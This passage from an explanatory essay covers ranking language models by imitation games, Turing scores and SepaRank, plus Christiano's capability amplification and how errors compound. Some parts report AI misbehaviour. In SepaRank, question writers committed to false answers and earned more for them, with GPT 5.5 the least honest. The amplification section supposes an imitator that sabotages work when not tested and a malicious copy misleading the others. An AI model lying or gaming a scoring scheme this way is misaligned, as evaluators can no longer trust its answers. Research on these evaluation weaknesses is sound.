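In separate runs with five pairs of models, Mitropolsky and colleagues fixed the number of turns at between one and eight and told the judge to decide only after the last one. Opus detected Gemini's imitation of it 40% of the time with one turn and 90% of the time with three or more. Gemini detected Opus's imitation of it 20% of the time with one turn and 70% to 80% of the time with three to five. Extra turns did not help Ministral 8B, which Gemini fooled almost every time.

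Opus did worse when it could choose when to stop. In the main trials it correctly identified Gemini in only 22 of 40 games (55%). The runs with a fixed number of turns were smaller, so some of the difference may be chance, but Opus probably often decided too early. Requiring at least three turns would be an easy improvement.

Any claim that A ≥ B should state both the tolerance and the number of turns, because A may pass as B at a tolerance of 0.05 in a one-turn test but fail at the same tolerance in a five-turn test.

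### Changing the judge's instructions

Mitropolsky and colleagues repeated some of the trials with three changes to the prompts. First, they reworded and reordered the instructions to both players, intending to keep the content the same. They ran about 20 trials with this change for each of the nine combinations of Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

Only one of the nine changes had a 95% interval that excluded zero. Opus caught GPT-5.4 in none of 40 games with the original wording and in 3 of 20 with the new one. Even if the wording had no effect, there would be about a 37% chance of at least one such result in nine comparisons. But 20 trials are too few to rule out fairly large effects. When Gemini judged Opus, for example, its success fell by 12.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 36 points to a rise of 13.

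The second change had a much larger effect. Under it, the judge had to ignore style and identity and ask at least one question that tested ability. The third kept these rules and also required the judge to ask the hardest questions whose answers it could check. The table shows how often the judge caught the imitator.

| Judge and target | Imitator | Original prompt | Style cues banned | Style cues banned, hard questions |
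|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Gemini | 22 of 40 | 1 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Opus | Qwen3 32B | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Opus | Ministral 8B | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Gemini | Opus | 23 of 40 | 9 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Gemini | Qwen3 32B | 25 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Gemini | Ministral 8B | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Qwen3 32B | Ministral 8B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
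| Ministral 8B | Qwen3 32B | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

All four judges accepted at least 24 of 25 copies of themselves under both new prompts, so the changes in d come almost entirely from how they treated imitators. When Gemini imitated Opus, the advantage was 0.26 under the original prompt, 0.02 with style cues banned, and 0.10 with hard questions. At a tolerance of 0.05, Gemini therefore passes only when style cues are banned, although neither model changed between prompts.

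Banning style cues in the prompt may not make the test a better measure of capability. With that prompt, Opus accepted Qwen3 32B as a copy of itself in 18 of 25 games, even though Qwen was near the bottom of the nine models on outside benchmarks. Opus's questions were probably too easy to show the difference. Without style cues, a judge needs questions that its imitator will get wrong, and models do not reliably come up with them.

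Telling the judges to ask harder questions helped Opus but seems to have hurt Gemini, which caught Qwen in 22 of 25 games before the instruction and 15 of 25 after. The number of substantive questions did not increase, so the instruction probably changed which questions the judges chose. Gemini may have done worse because it gave too much weight to correct answers to hard questions.

An experimenter should at least run the test with both the original prompt and the one that tells the judge to ignore style. If A passes only when the judge must ignore style, A may match B's ability on the questions asked without sounding like B. If A fails with both prompts, the transcripts can show whether it also gave wrong answers.

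### Using an outside judge

Mitropolsky and colleagues also tried fixed judges, which the simpler transitivity theorem requires. Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 32B each judged imitations among a group made up of the four judges and GPT-5.4. The prompts gave both players the target's name but did not identify the judge to the imitator. Each combination of judge, imitator and target had ten trials.

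The table shows how often each judge accepted an imitator, averaged over targets other than the judge itself.

| Imitator | Judge: Opus | Judge: Gemini | Judge: DeepSeek | Judge: Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66% | 0% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemini | 49% | – | 93% | 84% |
| Opus | – | 3% | 96% | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 34% | 0% | – | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 0% | 83% | – |

Mitropolsky and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Qwen accepted most imitators and could not sort the models into levels at any tolerance above zero. They report that Opus and Gemini could, and that Opus still separated some models at a tolerance of 0.3.

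Gemini rejected almost every imitation, so f is close to zero for all imitators and the advantage is about half the rate at which Gemini accepts the genuine target. Except for imitations of Gemini itself, its levels therefore mostly reflect how easily it recognises each target, and are weak evidence of which model imitates best. Opus was the only one of the four judges that both accepted and rejected a good share of imitations, and its acceptance rates clearly differ between imitators.

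An outside judge also needs accurate information about the target. Bai and colleagues found that most models could identify the major model families, but few had information about GLM, a Chinese family. In one case GPT-5 ruled itself out as a possible author on the grounds that OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet. A judge with missing or outdated information may reject the genuine target, so each outside judge needs to be tested separately in games with genuine copies of every target.

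The judge could also be an ordinary program. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer to a set of questions with one-word answers, then used these frequencies to find the model most likely to have given a new set of answers. With 40 answers, the program identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Giving the models the persona of a friendly assistant called Ava lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

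These models were not trying to pass as one another, so the program might do worse in an imitation test. Still, short answers contain a lot of identifying information that model judges often miss. But a model's favourite sound or dessert has nothing to do with its ability, so a judge this accurate could reject a very capable imitator over such details.

### How many trials a result needs

With only 25 or 40 trials, the usual way of calculating error bars can mislead. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in simulations that 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points. The method fails completely when every result is the same, as when GPT-5.4 fooled Opus in 40 of 40 games, because the formula then gives an error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval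 instead. The Wilson interval for GPT-5.4's rate against Opus runs from 91% to 100%.

Mitropolsky and colleagues use Wilson intervals and combine them to get an interval for d. Applied to their results, this method gives three quite different answers at a tolerance of 0.05:

| Imitator and target | Estimated advantage | 95% interval | Passes at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as Opus | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | Yes |
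| GPT-5.4 as Gemini | 0.125 | 0.04 to 0.20 | Unclear |
| Gemini as Opus | 0.26 | 0.17 to 0.33 | No |

With 25 trials of each kind, the interval's upper limit would be about 0.07 even if the judge accepted every copy and every imitator. Each interval also applies only to its own pair, so across all 72 pairs of different models, on average three or four intervals would miss the true value.

An experimenter planning a larger study can use the worst-case standard error given earlier, ¼√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), which applies when the judge accepts half its partners. With n games of each kind, a standard error of s requires n = 1/(8s²).

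| Games of each kind | Worst-case standard error of d |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.112 |
| 25 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 0.056 |
| 200 | 0.025 |
| 800 | 0.0125 |
| 80,000 | 0.00125 |

The last row matches the worked case for the main transitivity theorem, in which the first link needs a tolerance of 0.0025. If the measured advantage is zero and the standard error is 0.00125, the 95% upper limit is just under 0.0025. Reaching that standard error takes 160,000 games for one link, about 74 times as many as in all the main trials combined, so Mitropolsky and colleagues did not test any link to this tolerance.

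Testing all nine models to the same standard would take almost 6.5 million games, since each of the 81 combinations of judge and partner needs 80,000. Fewer games would be enough if the judges accepted nearly everyone or nearly no one. The models would also have to stay the same throughout, and hosted models often become unavailable. By the time St. Amand and colleagues published their study, the original providers had withdrawn several of the models in it.

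## Turning pairwise results into a ranking of capability

Pairwise results give a full ranking only if two conditions hold. First, whenever system A can pass as B and B can pass as C, A must also be able to pass as C. Second, in every pair, at least one system must be able to pass as the other. The nine models in the 2026 trials met neither condition.

### Chains that do not close

Mitropolsky and colleagues looked at two-step chains, in which one model passed as a second and the second passed as a third. A chain closes if the first model also passed as the third. At a tolerance of zero, just under 60% of the chains closed, both with and without specimens.

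Sampling error alone could produce a figure like that. If all nine models were identical, the true advantage would be zero for every pair, and every chain should close. But each measured advantage would still come out above zero about half the time. The estimates for A as C and B as C both use C's acceptance rate for its own copies, so they tend to err in the same direction. Ignoring exact ties, about two thirds of the chains would close. A result just under 60% is therefore weak evidence against transitivity.

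A high closure rate is also weak evidence for transitivity. If half of all pairs passed at random, about half of the chains would close, so an experimenter should compare the closure rate with the share of pairs that pass. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that the closure rate rises towards 100% as the tolerance approaches 0.5, but this has to happen, because at 0.5 every system passes as every other.

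One chain among the three leading models, which played more games, shows a failure that chance is unlikely to explain:

- d(Gemini, GPT-5.4) = 0.063
- d(GPT-5.4, Opus) = −0.013
- d(Gemini, Opus) = 0.263

At a tolerance of 0.10, Gemini passes as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 passes as Opus, but Gemini does not pass as Opus. If the errors added, Gemini's error in imitating Opus would be at most 0.05. The measured error is 0.21 higher, about four standard errors.

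This does not contradict the main transitivity theorem, because GPT-5.4 probably did not act as a recursive judge, which would run Opus's test in some of its games. Even if all the other assumptions held perfectly, the three numbers would be consistent with the theorem as long as GPT-5.4 ran Opus's test in no more than about 23% of its games, since 0.063/0.23 − 0.013 is about 0.26.

GPT-5.4 may also be unable to judge as Opus does. It rejected most of its own copies, while Opus accepted nearly all of its own. Unless GPT-5.4 accepts far more copies when it acts as Opus, the two would give very different verdicts. Alternatively, Gemini may imitate Opus better when it copies GPT-5.4's imitation of Opus than when it is told to imitate Opus directly, but nobody has tested this.

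The simplest explanation is that the first link means very little, because any system passes as GPT-5.4 at a tolerance of 0.09. A chain through such a judge can connect two systems that have nothing in common.

### Pairs that neither system wins

The trials also contradict Mitropolsky's March 2026 claim that any two systems are comparable, because Gemini and Opus each failed to pass as the other. The advantage was 0.263 in both directions. At any tolerance below that, neither system ranks above the other and they do not tie, so the order is at best partial.

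The table shows how the three leading models compare at different tolerances.

| Pair | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Opus | GPT-5.4 higher | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Gemini and GPT-5.4 | Unranked | Gemini higher | Tie | Tie |
| Gemini and Opus | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Tie |

No tolerance puts the three models in order. At 0.05, the results form a valid partial order, but it ranks only one of the three pairs. At 0.10, Gemini ranks above GPT-5.4, which ties with Opus, so Gemini should also rank above Opus, but it doesn't. At 0.30, all three tie.

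One could force an order by counting Gemini as at least equal to Opus because a chain of pairwise results connects them, but this would use GPT-5.4's verdicts to override the 40 games in which Opus judged Gemini directly.

### Turing scores

Chess has a similar problem, since one player may beat a second who beats a third and still lose to the third. Chess federations use ratings based on many games, and Mitropolsky and colleagues do something like this with three averages, which they call Turing scores:

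- The fooling score is the share of a model's imitations that the other models accept, averaged over those models.
- The distinguishing score is the model's average chance of a correct verdict when it judges. It is half the rate at which the model accepts its own copies, plus half the average rate at which it rejects imitators.
- The combined score is the average of the other two.

The distinguishing score is ½ plus the model's average advantage against its imitators. The combined score is the model's chance of success if we pick its opponent at random and toss a coin to decide whether the model imitates or judges.

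The table gives the results, along with each model's rank on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

| Model | Fooling | Distinguishing | Combined | Combined, with specimens | Index rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 | 0.796 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.703 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 | 0.726 | 2 |
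| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 | 0.697 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 0.641 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 0.569 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 | 0.512 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 | 0.500 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 0.372 | 9 |

The combined score puts the models in almost the same order as the index. Mitropolsky and colleagues call this their most surprising finding, because the imitation games use no fixed questions. They also compare the scores with the Arena leaderboard and with LiveBench, a benchmark designed to limit leaks of test questions into training data. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from their published ranks, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

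| Score | Index (9 models) | LiveBench (6 models) | Arena (8 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Distinguishing | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Combined | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The combined score and the index each correlate with Arena at 0.83 on the same eight models. Neither half of the combined score does consistently well on its own. This is largely because of GPT-5.4, which ranks first at fooling, sixth at distinguishing, and third when the two are averaged.

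The agreement is good evidence that the games can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is much weaker evidence for the order of the strong ones. A different model ranks first on each of the three leaderboards. The standard error of a combined score can be around 0.02, and only 0.04 separates Gemini from GPT-5.4. With specimens, GPT-5.4 and Opus swapped places.

### What the averages hide

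Averaging the scores always produces an order, even when the pairwise results form a cycle, so the resulting ranking is not evidence that imitation is transitive.

Similar scores can also come from opposite behaviour. GPT-5.4 and Ministral 8B were both poor judges, scoring 0.550 and 0.510 at distinguishing their own copies from imitators. GPT-5.4 rejected about 92% of imitators but also most of its own copies, while Ministral accepted all its own copies but rejected only about 2% of imitators.

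GPT-5.4's harshness as a judge also helps its own rank. Every other model's fooling score includes games in which GPT-5.4 was the judge and rejected almost everything, but GPT-5.4's own score includes no such games. Across the seven judges that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini faced, GPT-5.4 fooled the judge 94% of the time and Gemini 82%, a gap of about 11 percentage points, compared with 18 in the published scores.

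The scores also depend on which other systems are included. Suppose A fools judge X in 80% of games and judge Y in 40%, while B fools X in 60% and Y in 70%. B leads by 65% to 60%. If a third judge that behaves just like X is added, A leads by 67% to 63%, although neither A nor B has changed. The level of the scores means little by itself, because if every judge always answered "same", every model would get a combined score of 0.75, nearly as high as Gemini's.

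Using one outside judge for all the games does not remove the problem. In the fixed-judge trials, Mitropolsky and colleagues scored each model by averaging its fooling rate with the rate at which the judge rejected other models' imitations of it. With Opus as the judge, GPT-5.4 scored 0.770, Gemini 0.646, DeepSeek 0.297 and Qwen 0.287, roughly in line with the benchmarks. Opus itself came first of four when DeepSeek was the judge and last when Qwen was.

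### A table of answers

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not measure capability. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagined a team that writes down every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this for each new message.

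Block's machine, which takes its replies from a list written by people, would pass any one-hour Turing test. But Block said that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the list did all the thinking. A table of B's replies would likewise pass as B, and so would rank equal to B.

Block considered the objection that no such machine could exist. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from perhaps 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That reply is fair for his purpose, but someone ranking real systems only has to consider machines that can be built.

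In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) calculated how long a conversation must be to rule out the table. Each extra bit of information in the conversation doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover. Shieber estimated that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, so no table can cover more than about 670 bits of conversation. English carries about one bit per character, so the limit is about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as he estimated, the test would need only about 800 words.

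A table that large would also be too slow, because signals take time to cross it. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates that this delay lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine one mile in radius that stores a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds, or about 19 words.

A smaller table might pass by luck if the judge asked only questions it covered. Shieber deals with this by repeating the test, as in an interactive proof, where a verifier asks random questions and accepts a small, known chance of error. If a system can respond sensibly to at most half of all possible lines of questioning, the chance that it does so on more than three quarters of the random ones it is given is below about 1 in 500 for 100 lines of questioning and below about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

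Shieber grants that Block is right as a matter of logic, and claims only to have defeated this one argument against the test. His reply assumes that the judge's questions vary as much as ordinary English does. If a judge always picks four questions from a stock of twenty, there are only 160,000 possible sequences, and a very small lookup table would be enough to pass. An experimenter using model judges, unlike one using people, should therefore check how much the questions vary from game to game.

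Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other, so he appears to play brilliantly. Shieber points out that interactive proofs have the same weakness. A present-day imitator with internet access could likewise relay answers from a real copy of its target, so the experimenter has to cut off that access during the game.

The table is a weaker objection to a ranking of capability than to a definition of thought. Block said explicitly that by intelligence he meant the possession of thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. For conversations of the length it covers, a table of B's answers is exactly as useful as B. But it would be a mistake to infer from the table's passing the test that it could also handle longer tasks.

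### Failing for reasons unrelated to ability

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the Turing test measures how human a machine is, not how intelligent it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the questions he had in mind. French thought most English speakers would agree that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal and that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear. They judge this from associations picked up over a lifetime, which a machine would lack. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), French concluded that no machine could pass the test unless it was a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human.

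Language models have since passed the Turing test without bodies or childhoods, at least in short games with ordinary judges. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), an earlier report by Jones and Bergen, lists questions about human experience among judges' strategies, such as "what does warmth feel like?" Models may have learned many of the associations from text. People may also agree on them less than French assumed. For example, one of the encyclopedia entry's two authors thought "Flugly" a terrible name for a bear, because it sounded like a rude word from their student days.

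The more general answer to French is that passing the test still shows intelligence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, anything with culturally oriented intelligence has intelligence, and Turing never claimed that everything intelligent would pass. This answer defends Turing's test but not a ranking based on it, because the strict relation A > B depends on B's failure, and all three Turing scores count failures against the imitator or in favour of the judge.

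Models differ in their training much as people differ in their culture, and a judge like Parikh's program could reject an able imitator for its habits alone. An able machine could also fail in many other ways. It might refuse to lie, so that asking "Are you a machine?" would expose it, or it might do suspiciously well, as Gans argued. Block distinguishes the capacity to behave in some way from the disposition to do so, and an imitation game shows only what the system was disposed to do at the time.

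The cautious approach is to leave a pair unranked when the imitator fails, and to count a pass only if the judge accepts copies of itself and has been shown to catch weaker imitators. This ranks far fewer pairs than the Turing scores do, but each "at least as capable" is based on a successful imitation.

### Style and secrets

Block worried that a judge might reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style. To address this, two new prompts told judges to ignore style, and one of them also told judges to ask hard questions. Under both new prompts, Gemini passed as Opus at a tolerance of 0.10, but Opus still failed to pass as Gemini, with an advantage of 0.20 with the hard-question instruction and 0.16 without it. Gemini therefore ranks above Opus under both, although the pair was unranked under the original prompt.

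With only 25 games of each kind, this is weak evidence at best, but it fits the idea that style made the two models distinguishable. However, Qwen's success against Opus under the same ban shows that preventing unfair failures can also let a model pass when it shouldn't.

Secrets distort the scores more than style does. A program that accepts only partners who give its stored password has a distinguishing score of 1. If it never fools anyone, its combined score is still 0.5, which would put it above Mistral Large, Qwen and Ministral.

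An experimenter can address this by using an outside judge who does not know the password and so cannot test for it, or by running every system without any private configuration. The experimenter can also report the fooling score separately, since the password program scores zero on it.

### Cost

The definition doesn't limit how much computation an imitator may use. Mitropolsky deliberately left this out of the March post, arguing there only that an imitator's hardware must be able to compute whatever the target computes. A system that computes for an hour before each reply could therefore pass as one that answers in a second, and the two would rank equally.

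If the experimenter hides response times, the judge cannot tell how much time or money a system spent on an answer. Turing separated the players so that irrelevant clues would not give them away, and the encyclopedia uses this point against another of French's ideas, measuring how quickly a partner recognises words. But a buyer may care about the time and cost as much as the answer.

Mitropolsky and colleagues left reply length and reasoning effort at the providers' defaults, so their ranking compares the models as sold. An experimenter who cares about cost could give every imitator the same token budget, or run the test at several budgets and report the smallest one at which A passes as B. The order may well change with the budget.

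### Ranking models by the questions they write

Some of these problems come from imitation itself, so a method without imitation can avoid them. SepaRank, proposed in July 2026, has models write questions that separate other models. It doesn't need a fixed question set, a judge or transitivity.

In each round, one model writes a question with two possible answers and commits to one of them. Several other models, the solvers, each give a probability that a given answer is the committed one. The question writer scores higher when these probabilities are more spread out. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.128, while five probabilities of 0.5 have a variance of zero. Solvers are penalised by the squared distance between their probability and the committed answer, so a probability of 0.5 always gives a penalty of 0.25. A model's total score combines its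 results in both roles, each measured against the other models.

This removes most of the advantage of using secrets. In an imitation game, a judge could ask "Is the number I am thinking of even?" and reject everybody who had not been told the number. In SepaRank, solvers who recognize that they don't know the answer will all say 0.5, and the writer earns nothing. The protection depends on the solvers being well calibrated, and weak models often aren't. GPT-4o-mini favored the wrong answer 40% of the time but remained confident, and its average penalty was 0.388, worse than if it had always said 0.5.

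The researchers tested 11 models from five providers in ten games of 20 rounds. Each model wrote one question per round, and five of the others answered it. In one version the models wrote ordinary questions, and in another they wrote short Python programs and committed to the output. The two versions gave very similar rankings, with GPT 5.5 and GPT 5.4 at the top and GPT-4o-mini at the bottom.

The rank correlation was 0.94 with an average of standard benchmarks and ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 with single benchmarks. As with the Turing scores, high correlations are easier to get when the models differ as widely in capability as GPT-4o-mini and GPT 5.5. The models were run with little or no reasoning to save money. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly under this setting and better in a later run with reasoning turned on, so cost affects this ranking too.

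SepaRank's main weakness is that it rewards lying, because the committed answer counts as correct even if it is false. One model wrote a question asking whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". In the version with programs, where the researchers could check the answers, 87% of commitments were true. The false ones scored 2.4 times as much for their writers, possibly because solvers that worked out the program's real output disagreed with solvers that treated the question as a trick. GPT 5.5 had the highest score and was the least honest, alternating true and false commitments on the same kind of question.

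In a run with reasoning, some solvers adapted by ignoring what was true and using the writer's earlier habits to predict the answer the writer had committed to. This takes real skill, but not the skill the question appears to test. Running each program and using its actual output as the correct answer would remove the incentive to lie, but only for questions that a computer can check, and SepaRank was meant to handle other questions too.

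The two methods also support different conclusions. A high SepaRank score means that a model did well against a particular set of models, but not that it can do what any lower-ranked model can do. Passing an imitation game before a competent judge is direct evidence that the imitator can do what the model it imitates can do.

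## Raising capability through imitation and amplification

In a chain of perfect imitations, each system can do at least as much as the next, so none is more capable than the first. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new system to copy an old one, likewise adds nothing that the old system lacked. The chess models in *Transcendence* did beat the players they learned from, but only when they chose their most likely moves, which works like a vote among the players. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs can cheaply reproduce most or all of the stronger model's performance. For skills that came from reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), copying costs far less than repeating the original training.

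A chain that raises capability therefore needs a step other than copying. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed one and called it capability amplification.

### Amplifying a policy

A policy is a rule that determines how a system responds to what it observes. Christiano thought good behaviour for a powerful AI system would be very hard to define directly. He hoped it would be easier to define a procedure that turns a policy A into a better policy, A⁺, by calling A many times with a person's help.

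In his example, A cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person can ask A how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and then how much sugar does. A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and A together form A⁺, which has answered a question that A could not answer alone.

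A⁺ may be much slower than A. Christiano imagines limiting the whole procedure to one day and each run of A to one second, which allows 86,400 runs in sequence, or many more in parallel.

To say that one policy is better than another, Christiano needs an order. He writes A ⪰ B if we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise in practice. He then defines which policies amplification can reach. C is reachable from A if either of these holds:

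- A⁺ ⪰ C.
- Some policy B is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

Without the second condition, reachability would not be transitive, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Christiano's proposal. C would then be reachable from A whenever A⁺, A⁺⁺ or any later policy in the sequence is at least as good as C. This relation is not transitive because a policy can be better than B and still gain less from amplification than B does.

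Suppose, for example, that the procedure splits a question into parts only when the policy says "I don't know". B answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly and says "I don't know" to the rest. A⁺ answers the same 50 correctly and guesses at the others, getting 10 more right. If a wrong guess is no worse than no answer, then A⁺ ⪰ B. Amplifying B leads to 90 correct answers, because the procedure splits the questions that B could not answer. Amplifying A⁺ changes nothing, because A⁺ never says "I don't know". Let C be a policy that answers 80 of those 90 questions correctly. Under the simpler definition, B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B, but C is not reachable from A, because the sequence stays at 60 correct answers. Under Christiano's definition, C is reachable from A, because the developer can step back from A⁺ to B and continue from there.

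### Obstructions

An obstruction is a proof that amplification cannot raise some policies past a certain level. It divides the policies into a low group and a high group such that amplifying a policy in the low group never produces one at least as good as any policy in the high group.

If some policy is unreachable from A, there is always an obstruction, in which the low group contains A and everything reachable from it, and the high group contains the rest. If amplifying a low policy could match a high one, the high one would be reachable from A and would belong in the low group. This argument works only if reachability is transitive. Under the simpler definition, B in the example would be in the low group and C in the high group, yet amplifying B gives something better than C.

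Christiano gives the example of a person whose brain stores a function f that assigns 0 or 1 at random to every string of bits. The only way to find a value of f is to read the string to the person, one bit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can learn the value of f for a string longer than N bits. A one-day procedure, for example, is too short for a string of 100,000 bits. Extra copies of the person do not help, because one copy has to hear the entire string. The low group consists of the policies that need f only for strings of up to N bits.

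A more realistic worry is a subject that takes longer than a day to learn. Christiano imagines asking people who have never studied calculus, each working for one day, to write a textbook on general relativity. No single person would understand the theory, so the understanding would somehow have to be spread across many people. He calls this a hard problem and does not claim to have solved it.

### How this order differs from the imitation order

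A ⪰ B compares how much we like the results, while A ≥ B means only that A can pass as B. Either can hold without the other. Someone who wants to win at chess would prefer a strong program to a weak player, but the program may be unable to pass as that player. A system A that passes as B when told to, but sabotages its work the rest of the time, satisfies A ≥ B, although nobody would be as happy with it as with B.

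Transitivity is much easier to establish for ⪰. If in every situation we like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then we like A at least as much as C, provided our preferences are consistent. They can be inconsistent when the differences are too small to notice, as in Luce's example of the cups of coffee. But ⪰ is harder to measure. An experimenter can estimate d(A,B) by running games, but nobody can compare two policies in every possible situation. One reader suggested averaging over the expected situations instead. This is more practical, but a policy can do well on average and still cause a disaster in a rare situation.

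### Amplify, copy, repeat

Repeated amplification soon becomes too expensive. If A⁺ makes ten calls to A, then A⁺⁺ makes a hundred, and six rounds of amplification make a million. Imitative amplification avoids this cost by training a copy after each round:

1. Train a model to imitate a person's answers to questions.
2. Let the person work on harder questions with the model's help, making, say, ten calls to it for each one.
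3. Train a new model to imitate the answers that the person and the old model produce together.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

Each new model then does in one call what previously took ten calls and a person. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes this as a way for an imitator to exceed an unaided human. For example, a user could control a robot with the help of an AI system that performs basic motions, and recordings of this could train another AI system to string those motions together.

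Christiano compares amplification to AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level. AlphaGo's search finds better moves than its neural network suggests on its own. The developers train the network to predict the results of the search, and the improved network then improves the next search.

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) objects that Go has an exact rule for who has won, which keeps the process on course. He imagines a network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Training a copy to jump ahead to the network's later states would save time but never get past the limit. Christiano agrees that amplification cannot do better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but he doesn't consider this a strong objection because he expects people would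 eventually reach good enough answers.

### How errors grow in the loop

In a chain of plain copies, the triangle inequality guarantees that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each copy. Amplification multiplies errors because each new system relies on many answers from the previous one.

Let eₙ be the total variation distance, after n rounds, between the model and the model that perfect copying would have produced. Suppose each amplification makes m calls and each round of copying adds an error of at most c. If we replace the ideal answers with the model's answers one at a time, each replacement adds at most eₙ, so

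eₙ₊₁ ≤ m × eₙ + c

The table shows the result for ten calls and a copying error of 0.001. The values in the last column hold if each copying step fails independently with probability 0.001 and a single failure spoils the final answer.

| Rounds of amplification | Worst-case bound | Chance of a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 1.111 (empty) | 0.67 |

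Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless after three rounds. Three rounds of copying without amplification would have brought the error to only 0.004. To keep the bound at 0.1 after six rounds of amplification, the copying error would have to be below about one in 11 million.

The worst case may be too pessimistic, because the person may notice an absurd answer, and some errors don't affect the result. But a developer could also underestimate the copying error. The figure of 0.001 has to hold for the questions the person asks during amplification, and these may be quite different from the questions the developer used to test the copy.

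### Voting and checking

Engineers deal with unreliable parts by using several of them. Suppose the person asks three copies each question and takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability of about 3e². Ten such votes add an error of about 30e², so the recurrence becomes

eₙ₊₁ ≈ 30eₙ² + 0.001

The error now stays at about 0.00103 regardless of the number of rounds, but each question takes 30 calls instead of ten. By the same estimate, the error levels off for any copying error below 1/120, or about 0.8%, and grows from round to round if the copying error is higher.

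The calculation depends on the copies making independent mistakes. Three runs of one model share the same training, so if one run gets a question wrong, the others probably will too. If the model is wrong 90% of the time on a particular question, a majority vote of three runs is wrong 97% of the time.

Voting also requires the correct copies to give the same answer, but many tasks have more than one good answer. Christiano therefore suggested a more flexible method, which he called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss the task, each proposes an action, and each approves any number of the proposals. The system picks at random from the proposals with the most approvals. If one copy is bad, the vote helps only if the two good copies can recognise good proposals better than chance. In Christiano's example, a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If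 the copies with good answers cannot agree on one, voting cannot lower the error below 1%.

He also assumes that the copies have roughly equal abilities, since a much smarter malicious copy could mislead the others. On long tasks, if one copy fails after the group has followed its plan for several steps, the others may be unable to continue, so the copies have to develop a shared plan as they go.

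The discussion leaves less time for the task, which reduces capability somewhat. If amplification multiplies the error by ten and one round of voting divides it by ten, the loop makes progress only if amplification adds more capability than voting removes. If a round of voting only halves the error, offsetting each amplification takes more than three rounds.

A developer can also have separate checkers review each answer, and request a new one if any checker rejects it. Suppose 1% of answers are bad, and a checker passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Then about 0.11% of the answers that pass are bad, or about 0.012% if two independent checkers must both approve. As with voting, the second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

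### Christiano's case against mimicry

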